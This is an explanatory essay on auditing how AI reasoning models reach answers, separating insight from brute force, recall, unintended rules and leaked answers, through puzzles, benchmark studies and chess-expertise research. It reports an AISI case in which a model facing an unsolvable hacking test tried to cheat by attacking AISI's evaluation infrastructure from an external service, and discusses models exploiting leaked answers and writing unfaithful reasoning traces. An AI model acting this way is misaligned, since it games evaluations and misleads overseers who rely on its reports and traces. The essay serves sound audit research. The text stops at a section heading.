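# Telling insight from brute-force computation when auditing AI reasoning

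## One right answer, several ways of reaching it

Auditing an AI system's reasoning means finding out how the system reached an answer, separately from whether the answer is right. Telling insight from brute force is a recurring difficulty. Insight here means using a structural fact about a problem to avoid examining most cases. Brute force means working through the candidates or cases until one fits or none remains, so the work grows with their number. The two can be outcome-identical, meaning that they give the same final answer on every case anyone has examined.

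Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one after another takes 99 additions. A shorter way is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. For the numbers from 1 to n, the same idea gives n(n + 1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving. With a million terms, the step-by-step method takes 999,999 additions, about ten thousand times as many as before, while the formula still takes three operations, on somewhat longer numbers.

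Teachers usually tell this as a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. For American Scientist's *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (2006), Brian Hayes collected over a hundred versions of the story and found none before 1938 that mentions the numbers 1 to 100 or the pairing trick. In the earliest account, from 1856, the boy hands in a slate with a single number on it. Later writers supplied different methods. Some have Gauss fold the list in the middle, some have him write it out twice, once backwards, and halve the total, and some have him multiply the average term by the number of terms. The three formulas always agree, but the reasoning behind them differs, and nobody could tell from the number on the slate which one he had used.

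The second example is a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8 × 8 chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? They cannot, and one way to show this is to place dominoes until some square has no free neighbour, take the last few back, try another arrangement, and continue until every arrangement has failed. A person could not realistically do this by hand, since even the intact board has over 12 million complete tilings, according to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025). The other way is to notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

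The gap between these methods widens quickly as the board grows. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports results for Kissat, a SAT solver, which is a program that takes a list of yes-or-no constraints, searches for a way to satisfy them all, and writes out a proof if there is none. For a 20 × 20 board, Kissat's proof contains over 65 million clauses, the statements that make it up. In resolution, the basic logic behind these solvers, any proof for the standard encoding of the puzzle must grow exponentially. Bryant and colleagues also generated proofs that reach the same verdict by counting. These proofs carry a running colour count across the board column by column and keep only its remainder on division by 3, which is enough because a surplus of two squares still shows up in the remainder. They stay under a million clauses up to a 140 × 140 board, and the method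 scales past 1,000 × 1,000. The program only wrote out the counting idea, which came from people.

In practice, much problem-solving falls somewhere between brute force, such as 99 additions, and insight, such as a single multiplication. Solvers like Kissat learn from dead ends and so skip large regions of the search. Hayes tried adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by hand and found shortcuts without looking for them. For example, the units digits in each block of ten numbers add up to 45, and anyone who notices this stops adding them one by one.

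Roitblat describes inferring an AI system's method from its success as a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. A system that used the colour count would answer "impossible", but that answer does not prove the system used it.

### How a reasoning model produces its answer

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights arranged in layers, which training has adjusted to predict text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

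Within a single round, information travels one way, from the first layer to the last. Each layer carries out many operations in parallel, and the attention mechanism lets each position use results from earlier ones. But the number of layers is fixed, so one token leaves room for only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Writing more tokens loosens this limit, because each written token goes back in at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. A model that really added a long enough list of numbers strictly one after another would have to write down partial sums.

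Reasoning models are language models trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. A single instance of this text is a trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and gives a justification. The reasoning model goes through the clues, proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and favours the coffee beans. Without the trace, a reader would see the correct answer but not how the model reached it.

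Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final answer, and in mathematics or programming a checking program can often award it automatically. A trace that ends in 5,050 then earns the same reward whether it contains a pairing argument, 99 additions or a number copied from a file. Under process supervision, the developer also rewards or penalises individual steps, for example for being valid or short. This might steer a model towards better methods, but Korbak and colleagues warn that it might also make traces less faithful, meaning less accurate about what produced the answer. A model rewarded for steps that look good can learn to write them regardless of how it reached its answer.

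### What may lie behind a short route

Suppose a model receives the chessboard puzzle and replies "impossible" after two lines. The model may have reached the answer through insight, by using the colour count, but three other explanations are also consistent with such a short reply.

One way is recall, which means retrieving an answer or a method met in training instead of working it out. Black's puzzle has been in print for eighty years, and Roitblat points out that models can report insight solutions to known problems because people have described those solutions all over the web. Recall is not always a defect. A model that remembers the colouring argument and applies it correctly to an unfamiliar board is using a structural fact, even though somebody else discovered it, and that is enough for most practical purposes. Recall is much less useful when the model remembers only that the answer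 to this puzzle is "no".

The model may also have followed an unintended rule, one that gives the right answer on the cases seen but is not what the problem was meant to test. An example is "If two corners are missing, answer impossible." This rule gives the right answer for Black's board but fails if the two top corners are missing, because three dominoes laid end to end then fill the top row and four fill each of the other rows.

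The model may instead have used a leaked answer, meaning one available in the prompt, the files or the grading set-up, such as a spreadsheet of expected results in the test folder. The model can use such an answer without solving anything, so the content of the puzzle hardly matters. The same method would have worked for any question whose answer was stored in the same place.

Psychologists use "insight" in a narrower sense than auditors need. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* describes a solver who reaches an impasse, reorganises the elements of the problem, and then sees it differently, whereas analytical problems can be solved by following a procedure. Not everyone accepts that anything special happens at that moment of insight. The psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon held that insight problems are ordinary search problems with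 a huge or ill-defined space to search. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* describes their evidence from this same chessboard problem, which more people solved when Kaplan and Simon made its crucial features more conspicuous. They compared the solver to someone hunting for a diamond in a dark room, who can keep groping over the floor or start feeling for the light switch.

An audit should therefore separate how a solver finds a fact from how it uses that fact. The final argument can still rest on insight even if the solver found the colour count only after a long search through ways of looking at the board, because the count lets it avoid a far longer search through arrangements of dominoes.

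### Where brute force can occur

Brute force is easiest to notice in the written trace, where ninety-nine partial sums are hard to overlook. The riddle is a small example, with three candidates. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that models resorted to brute force in written solutions to brainteasers that had a shorter, more creative solution.

Brute-force computation can also take place in code. Many AI systems let the model write and run a program, and a loop over a million numbers takes only a line or two. The work still grows with the number of cases, but the processor does it, so the visible text stays short. This is a legitimate method. Hayes remarks that the plain loop may well be the best strategy for a pupil with a programmable machine, since a cleverer program would be no quicker to write, test and prove correct. An auditor can usually see what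 happened from the code and its logs, but not from the final message alone.

There is less evidence about what happens inside the network. Each layer does many things in parallel, so a network could in principle compare several candidates between one token and the next and write down only the one it selects. The argument from working memory does not rule this out, because it limits how many dependent steps the network can take without passing through the text and has little bearing on how many alternatives it can handle in parallel. Whether a particular model does this is an empirical question that a trace cannot settle.

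Finally, the search may be spread over many attempts. A developer can run one model a thousand times on the same problem, use a checking program to discard the failures, and publish the trace that passed, which in mathematics may be a proof. That trace may be short and elegant and show no trial and error, because the trial and error took place in the selection. Only the people who ran the attempts know how many there were.

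These possibilities can occur in any combination. A model might recall a method, code it as an exhaustive loop, and do so in each of fifty parallel runs. Three of the four possibilities leave the trace short, so a short trace by itself is poor evidence that a model had an insight.

### Why the method matters to an auditor

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists three occasions for oversight: audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. How a model reached its answer matters in all three, though not always for the same reason.

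Before deployment, the main worry is whether success will carry over to new or larger cases. A search that succeeds on an 8 × 8 board may exhaust its budget at 20 × 20, whereas the colour count works at any size. The rule about missing corners fails on the next variant, and a leaked answer is no longer available once the file containing it is gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-deployment tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be. The Report attributes the gap to tests that miss the complexity of real tasks. Unintended rules and leaked answers would also widen the gap, and better-designed tasks alone would not remove them.

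A more basic concern is whether the model did the task at all. AISI describes a test of hacking skills that its staff had accidentally misconfigured, so that no solution existed. The model kept trying to cheat. It wrote and ran code on an external service on the open internet to try to break into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The model could have passed that test only by cheating, and a table of scores would have listed the pass with the others. AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some.

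How a model reaches an answer also affects whether its stated reasons can be relied on. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, but they concede that traces are incomplete records of the model's reasoning. A model might recall the answer to Black's puzzle and then write the colour argument above it. The argument is valid, so this makes no difference to a reader who only wants to know about dominoes, but it is more worrying for one who relies on the same model's traces to catch misconduct. The trace contains a good argument that the model didn't use to reach its answer.

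Brute force is still as good a source of truth as insight. Lam's problem is whether there is a projective plane of order ten, a finite geometry with 111 points and 111 lines. Exhaustive computer search has shown that there isn't. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020) reports a search that also relied partly on structure. The researchers first cut the starting configurations down to 639,075 that are essentially different from one another. They then split the remaining work into over 312 million pieces, and the search produced about 110 tebibytes of proofs. A separate program checked those proofs in about 33,000 core hours, confirming that the solver had overlooked no solution to its sub-problems.

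One successful tiling is enough to prove that a board can be tiled, however the solver found it. To prove by brute force that a board can't be tiled, a solver has to rule out every arrangement, because any it hasn't checked might work. A model that tries forty arrangements, gives up and answers "impossible" is guessing, even though the answer is correct for Black's board.

Errors can be harder to notice when a model uses a shortcut. A model that multiplies the average of the first and last terms by the number of terms will correctly add up any evenly spaced list, however long, with very little computation. But given 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which are not evenly spaced, it returns 42.5 instead of the correct sum, 31.

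## Stating the rival procedures and varying the problem to separate them

Watching a system's behaviour, for however long, may not reveal its method. The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The number of conversations two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose programmers pick out every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and record them all on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each time the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and repeats the process. It can reply sensibly to anything just by looking up replies. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

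Another of Block's examples is closer to what auditors meet in practice. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He is using leaked answers, but his moves are brilliant, so studying them would not expose him. The way to find out is to change the conditions under which he plays, for example by taking away one of the boards.

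Block considers the objection that the talking machine could never exist. He estimates that there are roughly 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses about a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, holds that even so, the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. An auditor can leave that dispute open, but the objection about size matters in an audit because real systems have limited storage. If the possible questions far outnumber anything a system could have stored, a run of right answers to freshly made questions rules out pure lookup.

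Block considers a suggestion, taken from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that intelligence could be defined as sensible behaviour without an explosion of search. He replies that accepting this definition already concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the processing. The definition is also ambiguous, because a system may avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it until the problems get bigger than anyone has tried. The two look alike on small problems, and human thinking may well only postpone the explosion.

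### Cost as evidence of procedure

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn was more hopeful about what behaviour can reveal. He called a model of the mind weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same procedure. Psychologists often complained that they could never establish more than weak equivalence because they could observe only behaviour. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, replied that the same complaint would undermine any science, since even a flat earth fits every observation ever made if one changes the laws of physics to suit. He added that a theory has to produce the person's answer, while other behaviour, such as the time they take or what they say along the way, is evidence about how they produced it.

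His main evidence is how the number of steps varies with the input. A computer that can fetch an entry by name needs roughly the same number of steps whether its table holds ten entries or ten thousand. A machine that keeps everything on one long tape returns the same entry, but the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the number of entries. The time for a single lookup depends on the hardware, so comparing the procedures requires at least two inputs, to see how the time changes between them. Differences on individual entries also count. Two programs that search a list from opposite ends take the same number of steps on average, but they differ in which entries they find quickly.

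Pylyshyn treats a match in how resource use varies with the problem as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, so the comparison can rule out a candidate procedure but not confirm one. He also warns against models that calculate a plausible reaction time and print it beside the answer, since such a model fits the timing data without using the same procedure. This warning applies with some force to reasoning models, because the length of a trace is part of the model's output and training can shape it.

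### From one answer to a short list

A classroom puzzle shows what each kind of evidence can establish. A corridor has 100 closed lockers. The first student opens all of them, the second changes every second locker (closing it if open, opening it if closed), the third changes every third, and so on up to the hundredth student. How many lockers are open at the end?

The answer is 10. A student changes a locker only if the student's number divides the locker's number, so a locker ends up open if its number has an odd number of divisors. Divisors normally come in pairs, such as 3 and 4 for locker 12. A divisor pairs with itself only when the locker's number is a square, as 3 does in 9. The open lockers are therefore 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100.

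A single correct answer is consistent with every candidate procedure. A model that replies "10" may have counted the squares, simulated all 482 changes, remembered the answer to a famous puzzle, or read it in a file. It may also have followed an unintended rule, such as "one locker in ten stays open", which happens to work for 100 lockers.

Testing more versions of the puzzle rules out some of the procedures. With 400 lockers, 20 stay open, whereas the one-in-ten rule gives 40 and a remembered answer of 10 is also wrong. But simulating the students and counting the squares are both correct procedures that give the same answer for any number of lockers, so right answers alone can't show which one was used.

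The amount of computation separates the procedures, since simulating 10,000 lockers takes 93,668 changes and counting the squares takes one square root. Errors also help separate them, especially if the auditor asks for a list of the open lockers and not just their number. A solver that makes a mistake while simulating will sometimes list locker 37 or leave out 49. A solver using squares may stop in the wrong place, but that mistake wouldn't put 37 on the list. Transfer, meaning performance on a related problem where the old method needs changing, further narrows the set of candidate procedures.

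This method works by elimination, so it is only as good as the list of candidate procedures. A procedure that nobody listed can't be ruled out, and it may fit the results better than the one that remains.

The time or computation a solver uses can also mislead in several ways, the most familiar of which is parallel work. In Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s, the time people took to search a memorised list increased linearly with its length, which looks like checking the items one by one. But a solver that checks all items at once, more slowly the more there are, can produce the same linear increase. *Cognitive Architectures* uses these experiments to illustrate how researchers can infer different processes from one set of results.

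With language models, part of the remedy is to count the tokens in every attempt. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared ordinary reasoning with a method that skips the long trace, makes several short attempts in parallel and uses a checking program to pick out a success. On MiniF2F, a set of mathematical statements to prove formally, the parallel method was slightly more accurate (36.4% against 34.8%). It cut waiting time by a factor of about 6.5, but total tokens by a factor of only 3.9. An auditor who measured only time would therefore have overestimated the saving in computation, and one who saw only the winning attempt would have overestimated it further. Counting the tokens in every attempt corrects both errors, but does not capture parallel work inside the network between one token and the next.

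*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that neither timing nor verbal reports can favour one computational model over another unless the states in the model correspond to types of brain state, so psychologists have to study procedures and brains together. This may be too strict for ruling procedures out. If an AI model gives the right count for 10,000 lockers in 200 tokens, without tools, it did not write out 93,668 changes, whatever happened inside. But the objection does apply to the positive conclusion that the model used the divisor argument.

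Stored results are harder to rule out because recall, like insight, takes no more computation as the problem grows. Auditors can test for them by drawing new versions of the problem at random from a range too large to store. This exposes remembered answers but not remembered methods, which most audits don't need to detect.

A solver may also have found its insight through a search. It could simulate the first 20 lockers, which takes 66 changes, see that 1, 4, 9 and 16 are open, and guess that squares stay open in general. After that, the amount of work no longer depends on the length of the corridor. The search might equally have happened in training. Varying the problem shows what a solver relies on now, but it doesn't show how the solver found it or whether the solver could prove it.

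### Writing the predictions down

Before running anything, the auditor describes each candidate procedure precisely enough to predict what it would do if the problem were larger, if it were worded differently, if a rule change broke the trick, and if the model had fewer tokens. The auditor writes these predictions first because almost any result can be explained afterwards as either insight or brute force.

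| Candidate procedure | Larger problem | New wording | Trick no longer works | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Right; cost nearly flat | Right; same cost | Right after extra work; cost rises | Little effect while the argument fits |
| Brute force in the trace | Right until the budget runs out; cost grows with the cases | Right; same cost | Right; cost still follows the number of cases | Fails on the largest versions first |
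| Brute force in code | Right; few tokens, but processor steps grow | Right; same cost | Right after a small change to the program | Little effect; a limit on running time matters more |
| Unintended rule | Wrong once the pattern breaks | Right if the new wording keeps the pattern | Usually the old, wrong answer | Little effect |
| Recalled answer | Old answer, or a switch to another procedure | Fails if the wording was the cue | Old answer | Little effect |
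| Leaked answer | Right if the file covers the new version | Right | Whatever the file contains | Little effect |

The locker puzzle could be reworded with lamps and switches in place of lockers and students. The new text should be as long and as clear as the old one. Otherwise every candidate procedure will do worse, and the comparison won't separate them. Some researchers go further and compare text and image versions of the same puzzle.

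Counting squares no longer works if only the odd-numbered students walk down the corridor. Locker 2 now stays open because student 2 never comes to close it, and divisors no longer pair off as they did. The right answer for 100 lockers becomes 17, made up of the ten squares and the seven numbers that are twice a square, from 2 to 98. A model that has only memorized "count the squares" will answer 10. This version is useful because it should make simulation less work, cutting the locker changes from 482 to 275, but create more work for a solver relying on the divisor argument, which has to be revised.

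If the model might be using a leaked answer, the auditor can change the answer in the file to a distinctive wrong number, such as 13. If the model then answers 13, it almost certainly got the number from the file.

The next table works through the original puzzle at three sizes. The token figures are invented for illustration. They are based on a model using 5 tokens to record each change, 200 for the divisor argument, 100 for a short program, and 20 for an answer without working.

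| Procedure | 100 lockers | 1,000 lockers | 10,000 lockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor argument | 10 (200 tokens) | 31 (200 tokens) | 100 (200 tokens) |
| Simulation in the trace | 10 (2,410 tokens) | 31 (35,345 tokens) | 100 (468,340 tokens) |
| Simulation in code | 10 (100 tokens, 482 changes) | 31 (100 tokens, 7,069 changes) | 100 (100 tokens, 93,668 changes) |
| Simulate 20 lockers, then guess | 10 (350 tokens) | 31 (350 tokens) | 100 (350 tokens) |
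| "One in ten" | 10 (20 tokens) | 100 (20 tokens) | 1,000 (20 tokens) |
| Recalled "10" | 10 (20 tokens) | 10 (20 tokens) | 10 (20 tokens) |

With 100 lockers, every procedure in the table gives the right answer. With 1,000, the last two no longer do, and a limit of 8,000 tokens would also stop the written simulation. The assumed 5 tokens per change hardly matters here, since doubling it would not change the rate of growth from one column to the next. An auditor can tell the program from the divisor argument by the program's logs, but can't use the table to tell the divisor argument from a lucky guess based on the first 20 lockers, because real traces vary by far more than 150 tokens. To separate those two, the auditor would need to use the version with odd-numbered students or ask for a proof.

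Models can also change procedure as the problem grows. A model that answers in 20 tokens for 100 lockers but needs thousands for 110 has probably recalled the answer to the famous 100-locker problem and worked out the other. An auditor who tests only a few widely spaced sizes can easily miss such a jump.

Many reasoning models have an "effort" setting, but lowering it for the budget test may not reduce the number of tokens the model uses. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort, and on arithmetic the average number of tokens barely changed. The setting seemed to cap the trace's length without determining how much of the allowance the model used. An auditor should therefore impose a hard limit and check that the traces got shorter. Cutting a trace at many points and restarting the model from each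 shows in more detail what the tokens contributed.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies to them

The best-known experiment of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a row, which takes at least (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks. Programs checked every move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1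 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and each had 25 tries at each size.

On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. Token use rose with puzzle size but started to fall near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of budget left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

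Written brute force doesn't predict this curve, since a model that kept enumerating would use more tokens until it ran out. Insight doesn't predict it either. The first replies took up another possible explanation, that the models stopped early.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, and in a replication by others, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the list too long. Even at 99.99% accuracy per token, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error is about 37%. The mistake in River Crossing was plainer. The boat held three, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs, so models were marked down for failing to solve problems that had no solution.

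Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result suggests that the models had the solution rule in usable form. It is weaker evidence of insight, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and recall would explain their success equally well.

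In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing from six pairs upwards. They kept their conclusion, and the data support their view that output limits didn't cause the failures. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where solutions are far shorter than any limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes rather than choosing to stop writing. Random choice of tokens wasn't the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% at eight disks with randomness on, and still collapsed there when it was switched off.

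The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi probably doesn't show that the models lacked an insight. The trick is to move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top, treating each smaller stack the same way. This removes the need to search but doesn't shorten the answer, which is the list of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves with or without the trick, so the puzzle measures how reliably a model carries out a long procedure. Shojaee and colleagues found evidence of this when they put the algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Puzzles with short answers, like the lockers, are better for auditing insight.

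*LEAD* (2026) uses a cleaner design for the same two puzzles. The prompt gives the model the best strategy, and the model writes down each move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell whether a model that failed chose the wrong move or lost track of the board. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so it has no long history to track.

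Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated parts of the Apple experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid the problem of long outputs, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. The River Crossing results were very different once they used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, a solution of up to 200 crossings. The hardest case, with just five pairs and three seats, used the most tokens and had the lowest success rate.

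This contrast is more informative about insight than the collapse is. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating until everyone is over, with every actor beside their own agent throughout. This shuttle moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without any search, but it doesn't work with three seats. The amount of computation Gemini used varied with whether a repeatable rule was available, not with the number of people, as predicted in the row for insight. Confirming that the model used this particular shuttle would require checking its list of crossings.

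Familiarity may explain part of these results too. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed after about four moves on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training. They also found that human contestants did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, whereas the models did worse, possibly because the 2024 problems had got into their training data. Comparing two years' exams is a rough test of recall, since every question changes and some of the new ones may suit models less. Changing one condition of a known problem, so that the answer changes but most of the wording stays the same, would test recall more directly.

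It is uncertain how much of this still holds for current models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says in the same article that newer models have raised the limit, though unevenly, and that most of the time they are probably still not learning the algorithm. Neither offers new measurements on the puzzles. The two positions lead to different predictions. A model that has learned the algorithm should fail only through occasional slips, at a rate that hardly depends on the number of disks, while a model that just has more examples to draw on should have another threshold at a higher number of disks.

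### Token counts and human solution times

Many problems have no obvious size that an auditor could increase. For these, researchers have tried using the time people take to solve them instead. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they timed people in milliseconds and counted the models' tokens, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware. Problems that took people longer also took models more tokens. Arithmetic required the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, required the most of both.

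For DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang report a correlation between human times and token counts that averages 0.57 within a type of problem and is 0.97 across types, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.57 means that human times account for about a third of the variation in token counts among problems of the same type. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven averages. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, an earlier preprint of the study with four types of problem, concluded that the models mirror core features of problem complexity in human thinking.

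Some of the match between human time and trace length could come from the length of the question, because a long question takes people longer to read and may also lead to a longer trace. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, and question length correlated with human time at 0.67. After the researchers removed the effect of length from both measures, a clear correlation remained, for instance for GPT-OSS-120B. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 invented words, found no general correspondence between tokens and human times, although it did find a positive link in OpenAI's o4-mini.

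Of the three published critiques that Hu and Wang summarise, the most relevant here is by Vankov and colleagues, who argue that models write long traces even for 2 + 2, so length may be a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang tested this with arithmetic problems that differed in a single respect, such as whether the sum involves carrying. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger of the two models showed the same pattern in its token counts. A general habit of wordiness is unlikely to produce that pattern. De Varda and colleagues defend the match between people and models as a fact about how effort follows difficulty, and don't claim that both use the same algorithm.

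Hu and Wang report a finding from related work on distillation that may be more useful to an auditor. Smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's traces kept the form of extended reasoning, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Two models can thus write similar traces even though the computation they use tracks difficulty quite differently.

None of these correlations alone separates insight from brute force. If the same problems are hard for people who look for a trick and for a model that tries every case, both will take longer on them, and the correlation will be high. As with the lockers, how steeply the time rises is better evidence of which method was used than whether it rises at all.

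These averages hide a difference between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, analysed matched data from people and five reasoning models. Both spent longer on harder problems. But on any given problem, the models used more tokens when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong. A long trace on an easy problem may therefore mean that the model is going wrong, and an auditor who averages over right and wrong attempts would mistake the extra length for the length the procedure normally requires.

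## Using timing, errors and attention, as studies of human experts do

Process tracing means inferring how somebody solves a problem from evidence gathered while they solve it, such as timing, gaze, the information they look up or what they say. Much of the psychological work is on chess players, whose skill is unusually easy to measure. On the Elo rating scale, the average player has 1500 points and the standard deviation is 200. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 76% chance of winning, according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011).

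The main question in this research is whether strong players search further ahead or recognise patterns that point them to good moves. Recognition overlaps with insight, since both let a player ignore most legal moves. But a player can recognise that a move suits a position without knowing why, which is closer to recall.

### How far chess players look ahead

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, an international chess player, ran the first large experiments between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud until they had chosen a move. His subjects included two world champions, and his main comparison was between five grandmasters and five experts, who were about two standard deviations weaker. In the preface to the English edition of *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1978) recalls expecting masters to choose better moves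 and calculate deeper. Their moves were better, but they did not calculate deeper.

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), Gobet repeated the experiment with one of de Groot's positions and 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes each. The table gives the averages for the twelve players at each level. A ply is one move by one side.

| | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
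| Mean rating | 2317 | 2101 | 1903 | 1699 |
| Positions considered | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Mean depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes before search began | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The number of positions considered did not differ to a statistically significant degree between skill groups. The other three measures varied with skill, though only some pairs of groups differed reliably. Masters considered about as many positions as Class A players but concentrated on half as many first moves, as one would expect if they recognised which moves deserved attention. They also searched somewhat deeper, as theories based on search predict.

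The longest line of play in the experiment, 23 plies, came from a Class A player, while no master went beyond 14. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way, so he had to continue until he reached a very simple endgame. A long search can therefore be a sign of missing knowledge, and strong players may do better partly because they know when to stop searching.

All these figures come from what the players said aloud, so they omit any moves considered silently. Players may also have little to report when recognition is rapid. Gobet found that rating accounted for 29.2% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and for 17.6% after he removed the effect of the search measures. He attributes the remaining 17.6% to other factors, probably including pattern recognition, but unspoken search could also contribute.

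The choice of position matters too. De Groot's was fairly easy for a master, who could see that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and through more positions. For strong masters, the figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Gobet also describes an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which stronger players searched fewer positions. In tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, masters searched 52 positions on average, and international masters and grandmasters only 23.

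Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, later repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Campitelli and Gobet reconcile the studies most plausibly, by proposing that experts rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is complex and they have time. An auditor who tests a model only on easy problems could therefore overestimate how general de Groot's results are, and conclude that the model doesn't depend on search when the problems just didn't require it.

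### What players remember and how they play at speed

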